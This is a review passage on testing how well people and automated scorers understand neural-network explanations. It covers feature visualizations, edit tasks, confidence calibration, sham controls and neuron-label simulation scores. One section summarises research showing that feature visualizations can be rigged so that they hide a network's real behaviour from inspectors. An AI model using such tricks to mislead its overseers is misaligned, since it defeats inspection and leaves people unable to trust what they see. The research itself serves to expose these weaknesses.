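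People reached the 60% baseline by guessing from the photograph alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues also calculated how often simple rules that ignored the unit would have been right. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have been right about 63% of the time, as would choosing the copy in which the patch covered the more uniform area, such as plain sky. An explanation of the unit therefore added about 7 points to what people achieved unaided, but only about 4 points to what they could have achieved with one of these rules.

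Careless answers probably don't explain the low scores. The researchers excluded people who failed hidden checks, and those who remained took longer when they had reference images to study. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

Accuracy differed greatly between units, which the averages do not show. It was high for one unit that apparently responded to a combination of yellow and black, which was easy to see in both the reference images and the test photographs. For most units it was near or just above chance, and for one it was clearly below chance. People also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the unit. Some errors therefore came from questions where the two answers were nearly tied, and a wrong answer to such a question is weak evidence about a person's understanding.

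The patch is another weakness. Its size and shape were fixed, so it could cover too little of a large pattern or hide several things around a small one. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues acknowledged that this limited the precision of their interventions, and suggested more complex ones for later work. Everyone saw the same kind of patch, so it gave no group an obvious advantage, but it may have kept all the scores low and made real differences between explanations harder to detect. The result is therefore good evidence against a large causal advantage for synthetic images, but weaker evidence that people can learn only enough about a unit to gain 7 points.

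### A better visualization method

Poor pictures could also explain the small gain. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, argued that the 2017 method breaks down in modern networks because fine patterns dominate the image. Any image is a sum of waves with different spacings, strengths and positions. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of each wave at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions. The resulting images look more natural. An optional mask fades out the areas that mattered least while the program was creating the image.

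The MACO study used a similar occlusion task. It recruited 191 people and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. Each person answered 57 questions about units in three networks. One group had no help, and the other three saw either images from the 2017 method, MACO images with the mask, or MACO images without it.

The units were in the output layer, where each one stands for a known category such as "broccoli" or "Nile crocodile", so the original way of placing the patches made the task too easy. In a pilot with 42 people, those without any visualization were already right 83% of the time, because one of the two patches often landed on the background. That left little room for any explanation to help, so for the main study the researchers moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

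Fel and colleagues reported their results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The last column of the table converts these differences into accuracy for an imaginary person who would score 60% without help.

| Help | Difference in log-odds from no help | Accuracy if 60% without help |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 0.26 (not significant) | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
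| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

Both versions of MACO were significantly better than no explanation and than the 2017 method. The figure of 0.26 follows from the other published differences and is close to 0.30, which corresponds to the rise from 60% to 67% for synthetic images in the 2021 study. Fel and colleagues concluded that the 2017 method does not help people with deeper networks, but their data are also compatible with the small benefit that the earlier researchers found.

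MACO shows that better pictures can produce a larger explanation gain. No group saw real photographs, so the study does not show that synthetic images are better than real ones. No group saw the category name either. Someone who knows that a unit stands for "broccoli" can probably guess, without seeing a picture, that hiding the broccoli will reduce the unit's activity. Units inside a circuit have no ready-made names, so the result may not apply to them.

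### Letting people make the changes

In the occlusion tasks, people chose between two changes that the researchers had prepared. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) let people make their own changes. It used text and a model's final output instead of images and single units, but it is useful here because the same people took a forward simulation test and an intervention test.

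The 173 participants read hotel reviews that a model had classified as genuine or fake. People are only slightly better than chance at telling these apart, so the participants had few ideas of their own about which words would matter. For each review, they guessed the model's verdict, then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in that verdict or, ideally, change the verdict. They could see the model's confidence update as they typed. Their edits had to preserve the experience the review described, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent rude staff.

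After every two practice reviews, people did a test review without any explanation. During practice, most groups saw highlighted words. For BERT, an early language model, the highlights came from LIME, from a similar method called integrated gradients, or from a simple model trained to imitate BERT by giving each word a fixed weight. One group also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict.

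| Explanation during practice | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts changed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from the simple model | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Word weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses, but the word lists more than doubled the share of verdicts that people managed to change, even though the lists were no longer on screen. The exact figure is uncertain because each group had about 25 people (the 95% confidence interval for the last group is 23% to 41%), but the difference from the group without explanations is too large to be explained by chance.

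Arora, Pruthi and colleagues suggested that people can learn a few links between words and verdicts without learning how all the words in a review combine. That would be enough to push the model toward one verdict, but not to predict its initial verdict. The study's design may also have hidden a small improvement in the guesses. People guessed before they saw the explanation for each review, and the averages included the practice reviews, so they counted some guesses made before people had learned much.

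Integrated gradients helped people change 23.6% of verdicts during practice but made no clear difference in the test. People could follow the highlights while they were visible, but apparently learned little they could apply to a new review. The word lists described the model's general behavior rather than its response to one review, which may be why they were easier to reuse. Readers of attribution graphs may also struggle to apply what they learn from one prompt to another.

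### Visualizations that mislead

All of these tests assume that the explanation accurately describes the network. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualizations can misrepresent it. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguished photographs from the artificial images that arise during feature visualization. The circuit passed on the activity of one unit, such as a feather detector, when the input was a photograph, and that of another, such as a donut detector, when it was artificial. The resulting unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed donuts.

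They could do this to every unit in the last layer, and could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualizations without affecting the network's accuracy. A company could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from an inspector.

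Few networks contain deliberate traps, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception V1. They took the visualization for an output category, such as "cat", and checked whether it activated the same units in the preceding layers as photographs of cats did. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, its activity differed from that of cat photographs about as much as the activity of photographs from unrelated categories did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualization and the photographs both activated the "cat" unit, but largely through different paths in the network. This is a serious problem for a circuit explanation, which is meant to describe the path.

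They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from a unit's extremes. Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's activity for image *x*, with a minimum *f*min and a maximum *f*max. Suppose a reader knows both values and the images that produce them. If the reader guesses the midpoint for every other image, the error can never exceed half the range:

|*f*(*x*) − (*f*max + *f*min)/2| ≤ (*f*max − *f*min)/2

For a unit whose activity runs from 0 to 10, this means always guessing 5 and never being wrong by more than 5. The proof shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule that predicts activity from the two extremes, there is a possible unit with those same extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether the activity for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These results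 hold for neural networks in general, including those trained on data in the usual way.

The theorem concerns guarantees, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that people reached with synthetic images. Real units may be much more predictable than the worst possible ones, and people have sensible expectations about which images resemble each other. The theorem also fits the sharp fall in accuracy on less extreme images, since knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its shape elsewhere. The same reasoning should apply to a handful of real photographs if they all come from the extremes.

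Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualization useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm those hypotheses. They recommend combining it with real images, although other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

### Replacing people with a similarity score

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost about $25,000. An automatic substitute would be valuable, but only if it agreed with people. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) found that quality measures computed without people ranked explanation methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the explanations were to people.

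In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) automated the forward simulation task with a program that measured how similar each test image was to the reference images and picked the more similar one. The program agreed only moderately with people's choices, scoring at best 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score was for units in the early layers of a ResNet-50, and scores were lower for later layers.

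Another objection to all these experiments is that patterns of activity across many units may be better to explain than single units. Klindt and colleagues examined this with their automatic similarity measure, searching for such patterns in an early layer of a classifier of small images. The images that most activated a pattern resembled one another more than the images that most activated a single unit did. This supports explaining patterns instead of units, but people had judged only single units, so the evidence for the advantage comes only from the automatic measure.

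Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had replied to the same objection. They argued that studying single units cannot be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance with them. They accepted that this does not rule out other ways of representing concepts. The dispute continues, with a claim in 2026 that most individual neurons are readable.

A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) introduced a more accurate substitute in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They used a newer similarity measure that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each test image, their program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The more this difference for the correct image exceeds the difference for the wrong one, the higher the probability of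 a correct answer. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 questions.

Across the units that people had already judged, this score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Even a perfect score could have reached only about 0.82, because human accuracy was estimated from about 30 answers per unit and was therefore noisy. The researchers then selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units from the untested units in two networks, and tested 236 new people on them. As the researchers had predicted before the test, accuracy was highest for the high-scoring units, lower for randomly chosen units and lowest for the low-scoring units.

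They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, far more than anyone could test with people. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

The program only compares images. It has no concept of a feather or a dog's head and cannot describe what a unit detects, yet it predicts which units people will find easy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. This shows that visual resemblance is enough to account for most of the differences between units, though it does not prove that people solve the task in the same way. A high score means that a unit's most activating images look alike and differ from its least activating ones. Because the program learned to match people's results on extreme images, a high score is not evidence that people could predict the unit's response to an ordinary photograph, or to one with a patch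 over it.

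## Measuring felt understanding against tested understanding, 2021 to 2026

People seldom take a test on an explanation they read outside an experiment, and they stop checking their understanding once they feel they have understood. Psychologists have found that this feeling is especially inaccurate for knowledge of how parts work together to produce a result, which is what a circuit explanation is supposed to provide. Researchers therefore cannot replace prediction questions with ratings of understanding.

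### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
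3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of these things and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a question that required an understanding of the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation and gave a final rating.

People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). Other researchers have since found the same overestimation in children and in experts. Training may make it worse in some cases. University graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday technology such as WiFi. An interpretability researcher's sense of understanding a circuit may therefore need checking as much as a beginner's.

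A fall in the rating shows that people revised their first judgment of their understanding after trying to use the knowledge. The later rating isn't necessarily accurate, since people who have just struggled with a question may become too pessimistic.

Rozenblit and Keil proposed four causes, which Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise:

- People overestimate how much they will remember of something they have observed.
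- People confuse labels with mechanisms. If they can name and describe the main parts of a system, they assume that they know how it works, even if they know little about the levels below.
- People find it hard to say what a complete explanation would contain. It is much easier to tell whether one knows the name of a capital city.
- People have little practice at explaining complex things, although they recall facts and procedures every day.

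Circuit diagrams make it especially easy to confuse labels with mechanisms, because they consist of labelled parts. The steps in the Dallas diagram are easy to follow and repeat because the labels are ordinary words and the reader already knows the geography. But a reader can know all the labels without knowing how strong the links are, or how the network would behave if one group of features were missing.

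A polished diagram of five or six boxes could easily add to the problem by making a shallow explanation seem deep. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people can misjudge a source's explanation in this way.

### Ratings before and after a test

Chromik and colleagues adapted the psychologists' procedure to an AI model that predicted a borrower's risk of missing a loan payment. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It had 100 trees, too many to follow by hand, and used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents.

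The explanation was a table of 16 loan requests. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the risk by 7 percentage points from a starting value of 32%. These contributions are Shapley values, which divide the difference between the prediction and the starting value among the model's inputs. People could also load more loans, or enter an imaginary borrower and see the model's prediction.

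The study included 40 people who took part on a video call with a moderator and 107 online workers who took part without one. Everyone explored the table for up to ten minutes, explained the model in 50 to 100 words, answered eight prediction questions, and then saw their results next to the correct answers. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the inputs, and 7 meant that they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and how the inputs interacted. The online workers had an extra step at the start, when they looked at predictions without explanations for five minutes.

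| Average rating after | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating by at least one point.

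Six of the questions asked people to place a borrower's predicted risk in one of five ranges. The other two asked which of three borrowers had the highest or lowest predicted risk. Guessing would give about 1.9 correct answers out of 8. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so people who had placed themselves above the middle of the scale got only about a third of the questions right. Their answers were often close, however, averaging 1.07 ranges from the correct one in the moderated group and 1.22 in the online group, compared with 1.7 for guessing.

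The two groups lost their confidence at different points. Writing an explanation lowered the moderated group's ratings, as in the original experiments, but hardly changed the online group's. The online workers had explored the table for 3.8 minutes on average, against 9.8 in the moderated group. They were also more confident in their individual answers, although those answers were slightly worse. The moderator's presence may have encouraged more careful thought, but the researchers recruited the groups differently, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

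Answering the prediction questions did not lower either group's average rating. Ratings fell only after people saw their results. A study that collects ratings after a test but before showing the results will therefore probably get ratings about as inflated as those from a study with no test.

The final ratings are not a pure measure of understanding either. Online workers tended to lower their rating even when they had answered five questions correctly, almost twice the group's average, apparently because some of them had expected an easier test. Their felt understanding rose by 0.42 points when they saw the explanations, but we can't tell how much their accuracy improved, because nobody took the test after seeing predictions alone.

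Six people in the moderated group thought aloud while they explored. They looked for general rules and often built them from a few striking cases. One such rule was that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which left out the effect of other facts, such as gender. Each row of the table explained a single prediction, so readers had to work out the model's general behaviour themselves, as readers of attribution graphs must.

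### Confidence in unsupported conclusions

Readers can also be wrong about what an explanation covers. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people online, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. About half saw explanations of a decision tree and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression. Both models predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

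- Model architecture, which was the whole decision tree, or the regression's equation with a table of its weights.
- An importance chart, which ranked the measurements by how much the model relied on them overall.
- A decision surface, which mapped how one person's prediction would change as two of the measurements changed.
- A counterfactual, which gave the smallest change to one person's measurements that would change the prediction.

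For each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of the statements. The importance chart, for example, showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk, so "cannot infer" was the right response to a statement that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk.

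In the table, the three approximate figures are calculated from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues published.

| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled | Correct on the statement it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

People who had the complete model in front of them were right about what it showed only half of the time, compared with a third for random answers. Participants in a study by Slack and colleagues, who ran small models by hand, also got poor results.

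People overestimated their accuracy much more on statements that the explanations left open than on those the explanations settled. On the settled statements, average confidence was 72 and average accuracy was 64%, a difference of 8 points. On the open statements, confidence was 67 and accuracy was about 28%, a difference of 39 points. The second difference is based on approximate accuracies, but it was certainly large. People chose "cannot infer" only 1.9 times on average, although it was the right answer to four of their eight questions, so their accuracy on the open statements was at most 47% and they were overconfident by at least 20 points.

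With two of the explanations, the importance chart and the model architecture, people who wrongly gave a definite answer to the open statement were more confident than people who correctly said that they could not infer one. But with the settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly.

Xuan and colleagues concluded, on mixed evidence, that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. People rated the decision surface and the importance chart as the easiest, and scored worst on statements that those explanations left open. But scores on these statements differed significantly from those for the model architecture only for the counterfactual. Each explanation was also tested with different statements, some of which may have been harder. And people may avoid answering "cannot infer" because they expect a question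 in a study to have a definite answer, which would have lowered the scores for all four explanations.

The open statements would still be a useful addition to tests of circuit diagrams. A diagram for the Dallas prompt does not show whether the same groups of features would act the same way if the prompt were reworded. Readers might assume that they would, just as people in this study tended to assume that the measurement at the top of the decision tree was the most important. A "cannot infer" option can reveal such an assumption even when it happens to produce the right answer, which a forced choice cannot do.

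### Preferred formats for written reasoning

Some researchers measure felt understanding less directly, by asking people which explanation they prefer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared people's preferences with their ability to find mistakes in a language model's written reasoning. GPT-5 solved arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then inserted one error into some of the solutions. Fifty people looked for errors in the six versions of one problem, rated how easy the versions of another were to understand, and then chose the format they preferred overall.

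The table covers the four most popular formats. An error counts as located if people picked the step that contained it, and a false alarm is an error reported in a correct solution.

| Format | Preferred by | Errors located | False alarms | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 4.12 |
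| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 3.28 |
| A reusable template, filled in | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred structured formats although plain reasoning served them better. The difference in preference was tiny, at 13 of 50 people (26%) against 11 (22%). The false alarm rates are also uncertain. Each person judged only one solution per format, and some of those contained errors, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could easily represent two and five false alarms. The difference in located errors is more convincing, because people missed more than 40% of the errors in the most popular format and almost none in plain reasoning.

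Ratings of ease identified the most useful format better than preferences did, since people rated plain reasoning the easiest and located the most errors in it. But they rated the series of smaller problems near the bottom for ease, although they located nine in ten of its errors. Neither ratings nor preferences could replace the test. The test measured whether people could find mistakes in a text, which a person can do without being able to predict anything about the model that wrote it.

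Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), separate groups of people judged answers they could not check. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In a study with only correct answers, this effect would have looked like better judgement.

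### Showing the parts can lower ratings

Displaying a mechanism can reduce people's confidence in their understanding instead of inflating it. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a ballpoint pen. Half the students saw a photograph of each whole device, and half saw one with its parts exposed. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, averaging 4.22 out of 7 compared with 5.37 for the whole devices.

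The students may have lowered their ratings because they saw parts they did not recognise, so a second experiment, with 381 students, used no pictures. Before rating each device, one group judged a true-or-false statement about an unrelated mechanism, such as how scars heal. Another group judged a statement about a purpose, such as what alarm clocks are for, and a third judged no statements. Average ratings were 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about purposes and 5.11 without any. This effect was much smaller than that of the photographs. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, so some students may have felt less capable in general.

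Zemla and Corral suggest that people who are asked how well they understand a device often think of what it does and how to operate it. Reminding them of the mechanism makes them consider the harder question of how the device works. Someone who uses a language model every day could also judge their understanding by what the model does and how to use it, and a circuit diagram might correct this.

Whether a circuit diagram would also lower people's ratings of their understanding probably depends on how much it seems to explain. The photographs showed the parts but left people to work out what each one did. A circuit diagram supplies names and arrows, which might restore the sense of understanding that seeing the parts took away. Studies of AI explanations suggest that ratings would rise. Shapley values raised them slightly in the loan study, and GPT-4's explanations of its own answers raised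 confidence with no reliable gain in accuracy. But none of these experiments used a circuit diagram. Zemla and Corral also did not test what the students knew about the devices, so the lower ratings could have been more accurate or too low.

### Separating the two measurements

The wording of a rating question matters because people easily confuse purpose with mechanism. Zemla and Corral describe work by Alter and colleagues, who found a smaller illusion of understanding when they asked people how well they understood "how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work" instead of how the pen works. A study of circuits could likewise ask how well people understand how the parts of the network produce a particular answer. It could collect this rating before the test, after the test and again after people learn their scores, to separate the effect of answering the questions from the effect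 of learning the score.

Ratings on a seven-point scale can show a change in felt understanding, but they can't be compared directly with accuracy, which is a percentage. For a direct comparison, people need to state the probability that each of their answers is correct. Their overconfidence is then the average stated probability minus their accuracy, as in the invented scoring example earlier. With two options, the scale should start at 50%, because someone who thinks their answer is less likely than that to be correct should choose the other option. Xuan and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 but asked for confidence, not explicitly for a probability, so the gaps of 8 and 39 points are approximate for this reason too.

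A group can have no overconfidence on average and still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a person states 70% for each of ten answers and gets seven right. The overconfidence is zero, but the ratings give no indication of which three answers are wrong. A second calculation detects this:

discrimination = mean stated probability for right answers − mean stated probability for wrong answers

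In the example, discrimination is also zero. A reader with high discrimination knows which predictions to check, and this may be more useful in practice than a few extra points of accuracy. Discrimination was negative for the open statements about the importance chart and the model architecture.

People also tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, so a study that compares the overconfidence of people with and without a diagram should give both groups the same questions. Even then, the group with the diagram could be more confident because of the information in the diagram or merely because they had one to look at.

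### Sham explanations and untrained networks

A study can add a third group that sees a sham explanation. Comparing this group with the group that sees no explanation measures what people gain from having something to look at, and comparing it with the group that sees the real explanation measures what the content adds. If a sham diagram raised felt understanding as much as the real one did, but only the real one raised accuracy, felt understanding would be no guide to whether a diagram is informative.

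Eiband and colleagues used such explanations, which they called "placebic", to study whether people misplace their trust. Colin and colleagues used their sham heatmaps to check accuracy. No study in this section gave one group a sham explanation and then measured both that group's felt understanding and its predictions.

This control is needed all the more because real methods can produce convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and the researchers had deliberately left out the usual correction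 for this.

An untrained network, whose weights are still random, is the equivalent of the dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples from many kinds of explanation. Heatmaps can still look plausible after researchers replace a network's weights with random ones. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features, have found apparently interpretable features in untrained language models. Searches for circuits in very small networks have produced many incompatible explanations, even when the weights were random.

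The paper also reports new experiments with BERT. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, which might suggest that the network had learned to represent sentiment. The researchers then gave the network random weights 100 times and trained new probes on each version. If *k* of *B* random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the probability of a result this good under random weights is estimated as:

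*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 1%. No layer of the trained network did significantly better than the random networks on the sentiment task. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the input, and a probe can learn a lot from the words alone. The probe's success was therefore not evidence that the trained network had learned about sentiment, though it may well have.

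This comparison tests the explanation method, not the reader's understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that its statistical framework is not meant for studies of what people understand, but its examples show why a reader's impression is weak evidence. If an explanation of an untrained network looks sensible, looking sensible does not show that an explanation describes anything a network has learned.

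Researchers could also use an explanation of an untrained network as a sham in a study with people, but they would need to check that it is uninformative, because it might still name the words in the prompt, and readers can make good guesses from those. Shuffling the labels on a real diagram removes more of the information, but anyone who knows some geography would notice that "Oakland" had replaced "Texas" and rate the diagram poorly for that reason. A believable but false mechanism would give readers wrong information instead of none. Their accuracy could then fall below the baseline, which would make the real diagram look better than it should.

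Even a trained network can have several believable explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. One circuit explanation includes only A, another only B, and a third both. All three predict the output correctly for every ordinary input. Their readers would therefore get perfect scores on a forward simulation test and have equal reason to feel they understood the network.

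An intervention can distinguish readers who know about only one part from those who know about both. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1. The output becomes 1, but a reader whose explanation includes only B will predict 0. If the researcher sets B to 1 instead, the output also becomes 1, but a reader whose explanation includes only A will predict 0. Only a reader who knows about both parts will predict both results correctly.

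## Testing feature labels in language models, 2021 to 2026

A circuit diagram consists largely of feature labels, so its usefulness depends on what readers can predict from them. Someone who reads the label "mentions of Texas" should be able to predict which texts will activate the feature. To use the label in a circuit, they also need to predict how suppressing the feature will change what the model does. Researchers have tested the first kind of prediction much more often than the second, mostly with language models rather than people making the predictions.

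### Labels from the most activating texts

Researchers usually label a language model's features much as they explain units in vision networks. They run a large collection of text through the model, pick out the passages where a feature is most active, and describe what those passages have in common.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took four collections of text and found the sentences in each that most activated individual units in BERT's final layer. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. A label based on any one of these collections would have seemed convincing, but a reader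 who used it on another collection would have failed to predict the unit's most activating sentences there.

To see how common this was, the researchers looked for a shared pattern in 87 sets of ten sentences, with two people judging each set. The judges knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether the set was random. Both judges found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets that most activated a single unit and in 14% of the 29 random sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the 33 sets that most activated a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all the units with random weights. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network treats a unit or direction as one meaningful item. On average, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

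Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences produce similar activity, and each dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, and a different dataset produces a different group of similar sentences. They recommended checking every label on several datasets.

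Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tried to describe features without using example texts. They inserted a feature's direction into a language model's internal activity and trained the model to describe the feature. The best version's descriptions agreed with existing labels 56% of the time, as judged by a language model, on a broad sample of features whose labels had passed a strict quality filter. But those labels came from the texts that most activated each feature, so this comparison cannot show whether the new descriptions are more accurate.

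### The simulation score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated both the labelling and the testing. They labelled all 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that most activate the unit.
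2. GPT-4 reads these texts, along with the unit's activity on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short label.
3. A model simulator, also GPT-4, sees only the label and some further text. It predicts the unit's activity on each token.
4. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and true activity. This is the simulation score.

The simulator does forward simulation on a single unit. For example, the label might be "mentions of Texas" and the text "Austin is in Texas".

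| Word | True activity | Predicted activity |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 6 | 2 |
| is | 0 | 0 |
| in | 0 | 0 |
| Texas | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 |

Let *a* be the true activity and *p* the predicted activity, with means *ā* and *p̄*. The score is:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

Across the four words, the true values differ from their mean by 2, −4, −4 and 6, and the predictions differ from theirs by −1, −3, −3 and 7. Multiplying each word's two differences and adding the products gives 64. The squared differences add up to 72 for the true values and 68 for the predictions, so the score is 64 / √(72 × 68), or about 0.91.

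The score of 0.91 is high, although the simulator missed most of the activity on "Austin". Halving all its predictions would not have changed the score, because correlation measures whether predicted activity rises and falls in the right places, not whether its overall level is right. A reader of a circuit may need to know the level too, since a weakly active feature may have little effect on the next one.

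Most labels scored poorly. The average score for a sample of 400 units was 0.16, although OpenAI reported in its summary of the project that more than 1,000 units had a label with a score of at least 0.8. Scores were lower for units in later layers and much lower for units in larger models.

The researchers also hired contractors to write and evaluate labels. OpenAI reported that people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people also preferred the labels with higher simulation scores, and larger simulators did better than smaller ones but did not reach human performance. The preference result addressed the worry that a label might help GPT-4 predict activity through a hidden code that people could not read, but it does not show that people could predict activity from the preferred labels. In the study of written reasoning by Lim and colleagues, the format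 people liked most was among the worst for finding errors.

### Scoring well without a good label

The choice of test texts can hide errors in a label. For each unit, the simulation score typically uses ten texts, five that strongly activate the unit and five chosen at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical unit that is active only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The error in the label will affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random texts. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

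EleutherAI, a research group that develops labelling software, gives a similar example. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

A program can even score well without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined the published data for 400 of the GPT-2 XL units. The files list the five most activating texts first. A rule that predicted activity throughout those five texts and none elsewhere had an average score of 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 had not seen the order of the texts, so it could not have used this rule. But the result shows that a simulator can get a substantial score by telling active texts from inactive ones, without identifying which words in them matter.

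Chen found a stronger shortcut in a test called fuzzing, in which a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the label. On Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels, most of the stored examples for one set of GPT-2 features have the most active token exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models, with active and inactive examples weighted equally. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and some of their positions are uncertain. The number of marks is more certain, and a rule that used only that number was right 96.9% of the time.

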